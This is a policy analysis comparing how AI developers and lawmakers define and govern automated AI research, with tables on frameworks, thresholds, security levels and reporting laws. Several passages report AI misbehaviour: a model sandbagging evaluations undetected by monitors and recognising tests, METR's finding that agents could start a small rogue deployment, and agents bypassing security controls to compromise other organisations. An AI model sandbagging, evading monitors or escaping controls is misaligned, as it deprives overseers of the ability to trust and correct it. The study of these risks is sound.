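OpenAI has already had to specify its Critical standard for one category, cybersecurity. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI says it had paused a training run, which it restarted on 28 August after setting new requirements. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model on 3 September.

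OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the new internal safeguards. The company encrypted the saved copies of the model and tightened access to them. It monitored every use of the model with tools, including the model's written reasoning, and the monitoring system could page staff to stop a task. New versions had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and then went through a period of restricted use. OpenAI paused noncompliant work until it met the requirements.

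This episode suggests how OpenAI would treat a Critical rating for self-improvement. OpenAI quickly disclosed its suspicion, before it was sure, and interrupted its work. It then settled on a standard and released the model within weeks. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it worked fast or set a low bar, because the public card only summarises a longer internal report on the safeguards. Cybersecurity was probably also the easier case, since OpenAI could restrict the most dangerous uses to vetted customers, whereas for self-improvement the most dangerous user may be OpenAI itself.

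### From below High to High in eleven weeks

GPT-6 Astra was still below High for self-improvement when OpenAI released it on 3 September. The company had recently replaced its older tests, because models were getting nearly full marks on one and some of the problems in another turned out to be unsolvable. The new set had five tests:

- finding and fixing 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days;
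- writing faster low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware;
- speeding up the training of a small language model on one chip;
- improving an existing open-source model within five hours;
- competing on 72 machine-learning problems of the kind set in public data-science contests.

OpenAI considers debugging a possible early sign of wider research ability, because bugs waste computing power and delay experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of 41 bugs, which was below the score OpenAI treats as indicating High capability.

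Each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points and Astra had nine left to fix, so the next model did not have to be much better to cross the threshold. The tests also measure parts of a researcher's job in isolation. OpenAI acknowledges that success at training a small model does not show that Astra could design and run a frontier-scale one. But High is defined by how much a model helps researchers, and a model could be very helpful without being able to do that. None of the five tests measures how much faster OpenAI's researchers work than in 2024.

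The same card also reports that, when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it, which makes low scores less reassuring. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. There is no sign that Astra held back on the self-improvement tests, but OpenAI might not have known if it had.

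On 17 November, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated only Astra, the stronger one, High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra reached this level. He also reports that OpenAI increased its monitoring and alignment checks, but doubts they would be enough "if it mattered most". GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

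OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model it was "deploying externally". The phrase leaves open whether an internal model had reached High earlier, which matters because a model can speed up research without being released.

The self-improvement rating probably had little effect on the safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that both new models were also rated Critical for cybersecurity. They therefore needed strong security and internal monitoring whatever their self-improvement rating. This made it easier for OpenAI to be candid than if the rating had forced it to build new defences or miss a release date.

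The decision about the Critical level will be harder. The biology chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of High and Critical capability. The self-improvement chapter has a section on tests for High and another on "additional informational assessments", but none for Critical. OpenAI may have considered Critical self-improvement elsewhere. But its models went from below High to High in a single release, and it may have to halt development at Critical, so it needs good tests for that level well in advance.

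OpenAI published its rating a week after Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold, but the two companies assessed different things, so the results don't show that they had reached the same stage. OpenAI rated how much one existing model could help its researchers, while Anthropic judged its overall pace of progress, based partly on models it had yet to build.

### Google DeepMind's recommendations to the whole field

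Google DeepMind began making security recommendations to other companies a year before Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations. In the second version of its framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described its security levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". It recommended particularly high levels for models that can do AI research.

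Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this approach in version 3.1. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. There are two for AI research:

- **Acceleration level 1:** people have used the model to accelerate AI development, with the result that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind recommends security level 3.
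- **Automation level 1:** the model could take over all the work of any Google research team that tries to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable cost. It recommends security level 4.

These security levels follow the goals of RAND's scale but not its detailed lists of measures. For weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends only "2+", RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Its weapons threshold covers attackers with low to medium resources, so the framework has no counterpart to Anthropic's row on novel weapons.

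Google DeepMind recommends less security for acceleration than for automation because it expects acceleration to come from models combined with a company's tools and working methods. A thief who stole only the weights would not get all of that. METR's findings at Anthropic partly support this premise, since in late 2026 the acceleration there came mainly from people working with AI. But the attackers that security level 4 (SL4) is meant to stop include leading states, which may have their own skilled AI researchers and tools, so the weights could be the main thing they lack. Anthropic's recommendation does not distinguish between acceleration and automation, and probably means SL4 for both.

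Google DeepMind addresses the rest of the industry most explicitly at the automation level. It writes that the field "as a whole" must adopt security level 4, because a state or company that stole such a model could quickly develop far more powerful ones.

### When Google DeepMind can accept less

Google DeepMind links these recommendations to its own decisions through its rules for accepting risk. Under these rules, a model that reaches either research threshold is secure enough if its weights have the recommended level of protection. It is also secure enough if the company otherwise judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. The rules also make an exception when the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

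Developers could make the recommendation ineffective by judging their security against one another's. Suppose Google and two competitors each have a model that can automate a research team, and all three have only level 3 security. Each could accept its own security because it matched the others'. All three would agree that level 4 was the proper minimum, but under such a rule none would have a reason to build it. Google DeepMind presents the comparison as one example of how it might judge security adequate, so it could still insist on level 4, though its framework doesn't require it to.

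This weakness is much smaller for the other half of Google DeepMind's mitigations, which cover how people and the company itself use a model. When the company assesses misuse, it may consider whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public, in which case its own release adds less risk. Its corresponding list for automated research omits that factor and includes how well its safeguards work, how the model tends to behave, and how severe related incidents have been.

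For a model at either research threshold, the company must also produce a safety case before releasing the model or using it internally in a high-risk way. It does not need these mitigations for "further development", so it could keep training a model that it was not yet allowed to use for important work, although the security rules would still apply.

Google DeepMind added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in version 3.1. The relevant level applies to models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the remaining risk from misalignment, including when it uses the model internally, and adds measures such as monitoring the model's reasoning if that risk is unacceptable. Anthropic's row on misaligned AI is similar, but it also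 covers whether people rely on the model enough for sabotage to matter.

### How Google DeepMind reaches a verdict

Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before first releasing it. It also sets alert thresholds to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model triggers an alert but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has become too easy, but it raises the same problem as Anthropic's rewording, because the people who want to proceed can also change the threshold.

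For automated research, Google may also rely on evidence about how much its own work has sped up. It reasons that outsiders might try harder than Google to get help with dangerous biology from a model, but are unlikely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. Its own experience should therefore be a fair guide to what the model can do. Anthropic changed its conclusion in 2026 because of this kind of evidence, after its tests had stopped being useful. The drawback is that almost all such evidence is private.

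Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a person or committee. By contrast, OpenAI names its advisory group, and Anthropic names the two executives who decide. The paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall, particularly the new lower tier and the stronger 2+ standard. But it describes the governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

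If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments. It says only that it may consider telling other outside organisations. Under this wording, it would not have to tell a government about a model that had reached a critical level if it believed its mitigations were sufficient. In practice, Google has published safety results for its main models. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level, though that assessment used the previous version of the framework, and Gemini 3 Pro is much weaker than Gemini 4.

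### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published frameworks in 2025 but disagreed about whether to track automated research as a risk. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

Amazon's February 2025 framework had a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. It had no lower threshold for models that only accelerated research. Amazon said that if a model crossed one of its thresholds, it would not release the model without appropriate safeguards.

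In the same month, Microsoft included AI research in a broader category called advanced autonomy, which concerned a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks by itself. It promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. As with Anthropic's earlier promises, the effect would depend largely on who judged what was sufficient.

Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for automated research. xAI's August 2025 framework had no such threshold either, although it covered loss of control over AI, which it measured partly by how often a model lied. Under those versions, either company could have doubled the pace of its research without reaching a threshold that addressed the increase.

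None of the twelve developers in METR's comparison of safety policies is Chinese. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published a risk management framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It is guidance for developers in general, so it is closer to an industry-wide recommendation than a company plan. The laboratory's accompanying tests covered the risk of AI research escaping human control.

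### The frameworks side by side

The entries for Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI refer to their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Separate industry-wide standard? | Definition of automated research | What applies below the threshold | What applies at the threshold | Where the verdict appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Replacing all research staff, or dramatically accelerating progress | The company plan and regular risk reports | Comparison with the recommendation; outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay in some competitive situations | Risk reports; in November 2026, a share prospectus |
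| OpenAI | No | High: an engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: full automation, shown by a superhuman agent or five times the 2024 pace | No safeguards specific to self-improvement | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt until standards exist | System cards |
| Google DeepMind | For security only, in the same document | Substantial acceleration, or automation of any research team | Misalignment assessments, once a model can evade basic oversight | A safety case; security level 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation | Reports on individual models |
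| Amazon | No | Full automation only | Nothing specific | No release without safeguards | Evaluations of individual models |
| Microsoft | No | Part of "advanced autonomy" | Nothing specific | Mitigation, or a pause if it is insufficient | Model documentation |
| Meta, xAI | No | None | Nothing specific | No threshold | No such verdict |

Anthropic promises unusually much for models below the threshold. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's requirements for automated research depend more on whether a model has crossed a threshold, so misjudging that would matter more. Relying on a threshold can also put pressure on the people who decide whether a model has crossed it, as Karnofsky described at Anthropic under its old policy.

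### One hypothetical model under each definition

Suppose a company has used a new model throughout its research teams for six months, and the pace of AI progress has doubled from 9× a year to 81×, so one year now brings as much progress as two did before. Everyone agrees on the measurement and the cause. People still choose what to work on, so the model has not replaced any whole team.

Under Anthropic's definition, this meets the conditions about pace and cause, but the model crosses the threshold only if the trend also seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If Anthropic expected progress to stay at the new pace, the model would not cross the threshold.

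**OpenAI** would almost certainly rate the model High, because a model could reach High by being a good assistant to each researcher, and doubling overall progress takes much more than that. If such an assistant doubled a researcher's productivity, the overall pace would rise by only about 20% in the earlier toy example, where computing power for experiments was limited.

The model would be far from Critical on OpenAI's lagging indicator, because an improvement that used to take 20 weeks would now take ten, and the indicator requires about four. At the baseline rate of 9× a year, five years of progress in one year would be 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000×. If computing power only tripled, algorithms would have to make nine years of normal progress in that year. A pace of 59,000× is within the range that Anthropic considers most dangerous, so OpenAI's Critical level is closer to the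 danger than to an early warning of it.

Under **Google DeepMind's** definition, the model reaches the acceleration level, assuming a doubling counts as substantial. It doesn't matter whether progress will accelerate further, but people must already have used the model to achieve the acceleration, so a newly trained model could not qualify based on a forecast. The model does not reach the automation level, and the recommendation stays at security level 3.

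**Amazon's** threshold would not apply because people are still involved. The result under **Microsoft's** threshold would depend on how much the model could do alone, not on the pace of research. **Meta** and **xAI** had no definition to apply.

If the AI help in the example only offset a slowdown, so that actual progress stayed at 9× a year, it would not count under Anthropic's acceleration route or Google DeepMind's. OpenAI would still rate the model High, because it compares what researchers can do with what they could do in 2024. OpenAI's High level is therefore the most sensitive of these definitions, which is useful for an early warning, but it also leads to the mildest response.

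A model that could do the work of every research team at three times the cost of the staff would cross Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times the cost, but not Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly comparable costs. This difference might disappear once the model became cheaper to run, but a company in a hurry might accept the higher price before then.

Two developers with identical models could therefore honestly publish opposite conclusions about whether they had reached the threshold for automated research. A company's statement that it is "below the threshold" means little without its definition of the threshold. A government that wanted one industry-wide rule would first have to choose a definition, and each company would have reason to favor one that its own models had not yet met.

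### Published ratings of the companies

Outside organisations have tried to compare the companies' safety work. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers on 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta received a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek received an F. In the next edition, in December 2025, OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C, while Anthropic stayed at a C+. No company in either edition scored above a D for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI.

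SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored only the companies' risk management. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute graded Meta clearly lower. The order evidently depends on what each rater counts. The scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and every verdict on automated research in 2026. They are better evidence that all the companies fell well short of the raters' standards than of which company has the best policy now.

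### METR's Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR put Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through the same assessment of the risk from AI agents they used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

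METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one in February and March 2026, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down. METR expected agents to be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months.

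The assessment covered the companies rather than particular models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals regardless of releases. This approach suits internal use of AI better than a system card does, because a company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The assessment also gave METR evidence about Meta, whose 2025 framework had no threshold for this kind of risk.

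METR applied one definition of the danger to all four companies, whose own frameworks do not share one. But it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell whether one company's agents were much better controlled than another's. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It called the exercise a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability, and recommended that the whole industry adopt regular outside assessments of internal AI use.

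## How shared commitments and laws carry recommendations between companies

METR could assess four companies by one standard because all four agreed to take part. Shared commitments put some pressure on reluctant companies, and laws can compel them. So far, both have mostly led more companies to publish safety frameworks, while leaving each company to decide how strict its own should be. No law yet requires anything like Anthropic's recommendation on automated research.

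### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigations, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

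The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its commitments. Most still published a policy. METR's list of twelve policies includes those of ten of the original sixteen signatories, plus Nvidia and Magic, which signed later. The six original signatories not on the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

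It is harder to tell how many companies have kept the promise to stop, because the promise applies only when a company decides it has passed its own limit. Anthropic's current policy is difficult to reconcile with that promise, because it usually lets the company continue when its mitigations fall short of the recommended standard. Anthropic could reply that this standard is not its limit for intolerable risk, but in that case it has not published a clear limit.

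### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies also exchange advice through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum's guidance on thresholds and risk assessment describes good practice in general terms and lets each company set its own thresholds.

This advice can affect which threats a company decides to examine early in a risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists conversations through the Forum among the sources Anthropic used to choose its priorities, along with commissioned research, outside experts and forecasters. At the time, those priorities were automated AI research and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic left out highly persuasive AI because it considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood".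 Outsiders cannot tell which conversations changed the company's decisions, so the Forum's influence is hard to trace.

### California's SB 53

Legislators now use the companies' frameworks as a source and point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) made publishing a framework compulsory from 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

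The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires each of these companies to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. The first is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. This is the law's most direct route for outside recommendations, but it is weak because companies don't have to adopt any particular standard and the law does not define an industry consensus. A developer could write that it had considered SL4 security, found no consensus about it and chosen a lower level.

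The Forum's guidance is an obvious candidate for an industry consensus, but the Forum's members are the companies the law regulates. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies, complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies are "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against".

A company has to follow the framework it publishes. California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the company does not, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

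OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity, is a possible test case. The Midas Project argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and classes the case as evading the rules. If that reading is right, OpenAI might also have broken state law, depending on whether the framework was the document it was legally bound to follow at the time.

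A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. However, the law still allows a company to weaken its framework publicly.

### Risks from a company's own use of its models

SB 53 also covers risks that arise before a release, which matters for automated research. A company's framework must explain how it reviews its mitigations before using a model extensively internally, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public-records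 requests, although an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include the pace of research. It covers a single incident in which a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evading control. A company could double the pace of AI progress without making any such incident likely. So when Anthropic determined in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, that alone probably did not require it to report anything to the state. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), concludes that California still needs to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement.

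The duty to report incidents is narrow too. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got around security controls and compromised other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. Most of the law's categories of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

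### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show they comply. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework, as well as a report on each model, and sends these to the EU's AI Office, but may limit what it publishes to summaries. The law firm Freshfields contrasts this prescriptive system of regulatory submissions with California's approach.

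A template by METR (2025), based mainly on the chapter, shows how much a company has to write down. It has sections on how the company identifies and analyses risks, how it decides whether they are acceptable, how well its mitigations work, and when it estimates its models will reach higher risk tiers. Such an estimate would help with automated research, where Anthropic based its determination on a forecast it has not published. But a company might share the estimate with a regulator in Brussels and never make it public.

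The EU's possible penalties are much larger than California's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $600 million.

### One document for California and Europe

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers both sets of duties in one document. OpenAI states that it is the company's "Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, and also uses it to explain how the company follows the EU code. The framework describes how OpenAI assesses and mitigates risks from cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

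The category of harmful manipulation comes from the European code and is not one of California's three kinds of catastrophic risk. OpenAI addresses both the code and California's law in one public document, so California regulators can see what the company promised in Europe. It is doubtful that they could enforce the commitments on manipulation, since the state's law concerns only catastrophic risks.

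AI self-improvement, by contrast, is not on the governance document's list of key categories, although OpenAI may deal with some of it under loss of control. It is one of the three main categories in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still describes as the foundation of its approach and which includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The framework also contains OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level for self-improvement, which the state may be unable to enforce unless the governance document repeats it.

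Anthropic has made a similar separation. Its *Frontier Compliance Framework* is for SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP remains voluntary. Anthropic said when it introduced the framework that it covered cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Two months later, the company dropped cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons from the RSP. The law therefore gives Anthropic a reason to keep assessing some dangers that its voluntary policy no longer covers.

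The industry-wide recommendations are in the voluntary document, so California cannot sue Anthropic for failing to meet them. But the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary risk report. For example, it could apply to the February report's mistaken account of the biological-weapons filters. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which would probably protect an honest mistake but not a deliberate misstatement.

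### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the act copies the size limits and much of the wording on frameworks from California's law. Companies will send their summaries of internal risk to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

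The new office can also write regulations, including extra reporting requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies this as a major difference from California, which relies on recommendations to its legislature to keep definitions up to date. New York might therefore be able to ask companies about the pace of their research without a new law. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three states' laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

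| Source of the standard | What a company writes | Who receives it | What is enforceable | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A framework with thresholds and a plan for reaching them | The public | Nothing | Most original signatories have published |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Nothing compulsory | Member companies and the public | Nothing | Available for companies to use |
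| SB 53 | A framework, a report on each new model, summaries of internal risk | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal risk and incidents | Publishing, following the framework, reporting, not misleading | In force since January 2026 |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | A framework and a report on each model | The EU's AI Office; summaries for the public | The AI Act behind the code | Fines possible since August 2026 |
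| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, plus a statement of ownership | The public; a new state office | Much the same as SB 53, plus any new regulations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. This helps explain why Anthropic's two kinds of standard have spread differently. Legislators have adopted practices that several companies already followed, such as publishing frameworks and system cards. SL4 security is only a recommendation because no company is ready to promise it, and it is much harder to pass into law for the same reason.

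### What Anthropic asks governments to do

Anthropic says it will promote its recommendations by setting an example, solving technical problems, and advocating through industry groups and to policymakers. Fudan University quotes Amodei as writing that the company helped pass the transparency laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is now advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

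Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, its most detailed proposal to governments, would require every large frontier developer to assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research, which is included because it could accelerate or amplify the other three. Each developer would test its models for all four risks, publish a risk report at least every six months, and certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the most capable models, and would publish a review.

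These proposals overlap only partly with the RSP's recommendation for automated research.

| Subject | Recommendation in the RSP | June 2026 policy framework |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must show | A strong argument that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely | Test results and an assessment of the remaining risk |
| Threshold for automated research | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | None |
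| Security | Probably SL4 | In proportion to the harm a theft could cause |
| Insiders | Controls that bind even the chief executive | Protection against insider threats in general |
| Who judges | Third parties that decide whether arguments are adequate | An independent evaluator, with a government agency able to act on certain failures |
| Consequences | Not specified | Fines, bans on further deployments, and limits on existing models in extreme cases |

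The policy framework has stronger enforcement than the standard Anthropic recommends for the industry, but it would require less of companies. Its requirements look more like Anthropic's own practice of publishing risk reports, which makes the framework easier for legislators to adopt and for Anthropic to comply with.

The biggest difference is the burden of proof. If the evidence is too ambiguous to show whether a model is dangerous, the developer falls short of the RSP's recommendation because it cannot make a strong argument for safety. Under the enforcement option in the policy framework, the agency could act if the developer had skipped a required report, hired an unsuitable evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. Otherwise, the agency would need a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, that the models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, so an evaluator's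 report that "we cannot tell" might not be grounds to act. Anthropic suggests limits like these to prevent a government from abusing its power, which is a reasonable worry, but the limits would remove much of the caution in the company's own recommendation.

The proposed remedies are also poorly suited to automated research. Most restrict deployment, but a company could speed up its research with a model it never sells. The required risk reports would cover the riskier internal models, so an agency might treat internal use as deployment, but Anthropic does not say so explicitly. In October, Anthropic acknowledged that the framework focuses on deployment and that governments may need to target the pace of development directly. It promised a proposal on the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026, a month before its deadline on pace.

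### Whether laws or rivals have adopted the recommendations

No law in force requires a strong argument about automated research, SL4 security or controls on a chief executive. Among Anthropic's rivals, Google DeepMind comes closest to Anthropic on security, but it began making recommendations to the field a year before Anthropic did, so its recommendations are poor evidence of Anthropic's influence. OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds resembles Anthropic's table in structure.

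OpenAI has also lobbied for its own plan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that the company published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Congress therefore has competing drafts from the companies it would regulate. This competition may help if legislators take the stricter parts of each draft, but they could just as easily settle on whatever all the companies accept.

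A national law would still leave out developers in other countries. In *When AI builds itself*, published two days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that arms-control systems took decades to build. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) supports the warning but points out that Anthropic never mentions China in its analysis of how to manage the transition. He thinks a global pause would be impossible without Beijing, and unenforceable without monitoring the supply of AI chips.

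Some pending federal bills would give the government a larger role in judging developers' safety arguments. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that another draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

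California's legislators introduced further bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that AB 1 would build on SB 53, while SB 27 would limit the share of computing power companies could use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for such research. This delay resembles the waiting period Amodei proposed a week earlier. If SB 27 passed, California would directly regulate the pace of AI research. Anthropic doesn't ask any government to do this in its industry-wide recommendations or its June framework.

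## What developers publish, what they redact and who reviews it

Until a regulator can judge developers' safety arguments, outsiders have to check them using what the companies publish, the models they sell, and the findings of any outside reviewers they give access to. This works better for some claims than for others.

| A developer's claim | How an outsider can check it | Where the check fails |
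|---|---|---|
| Jailbreakers can't reliably get past our filters | Attack the public models | The filters may be off somewhere outsiders can't reach, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms |
| State-backed attackers can't steal our weights | Rely on a reviewer with inside access | Publishing the details would help attackers |
| Our internal models won't commit sabotage | Read the risk report and any review of it | Outsiders can't run the models |
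| AI hasn't doubled the pace of our research | Track the scores of public models | The best models and measurements are private |

Anthropic's recommendation for automated research depends heavily on security, internal models and the pace of progress. The public has to trust either the company or a reviewer on all three.

### How out of date a risk report can be

Anthropic can publish its risk reports six months apart, and each report's coverage can end 30 days before publication, so the public's information can be about seven months out of date. For example, if staff began using an internal model on 16 July 2026, the day after the August report's coverage date, the public might not hear about it until the next report, due on 14 February 2027. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, the models now improve as much in seven months as they used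 to in fourteen.

Off-cycle updates should shorten the gap for the most dangerous models. For an internal model, however, the 30-day deadline starts only when Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks. The RSP sets no deadline for that determination, so it could come long after staff start using the model. Anthropic has to compare each model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, so it can't avoid an update by improving its models in small steps.

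Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July so that staff wouldn't have to work last-minute changes into a long report. It wants risk reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months. The coverage date is reasonable if the company also reports important news that arrives after it, as it did in August.

### Model 2 and the models that stay inside

According to Axios, Anthropic used Mythos 5 and Model 2, the unreleased model it disclosed in August, "heavily" for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. It saw a "noticeable improvement" from Model 2 on many internal tasks, though smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, such as Model 2. A developer that reported on models only when it released them would not have had to disclose a model like this.

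Internal models matter for automated research because they can write training code, run experiments and produce data for their successors as soon as staff have access to them, even if they have no customers. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates that AI companies can run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public can. Even a model that anyone can buy may therefore achieve more inside the company that built it.

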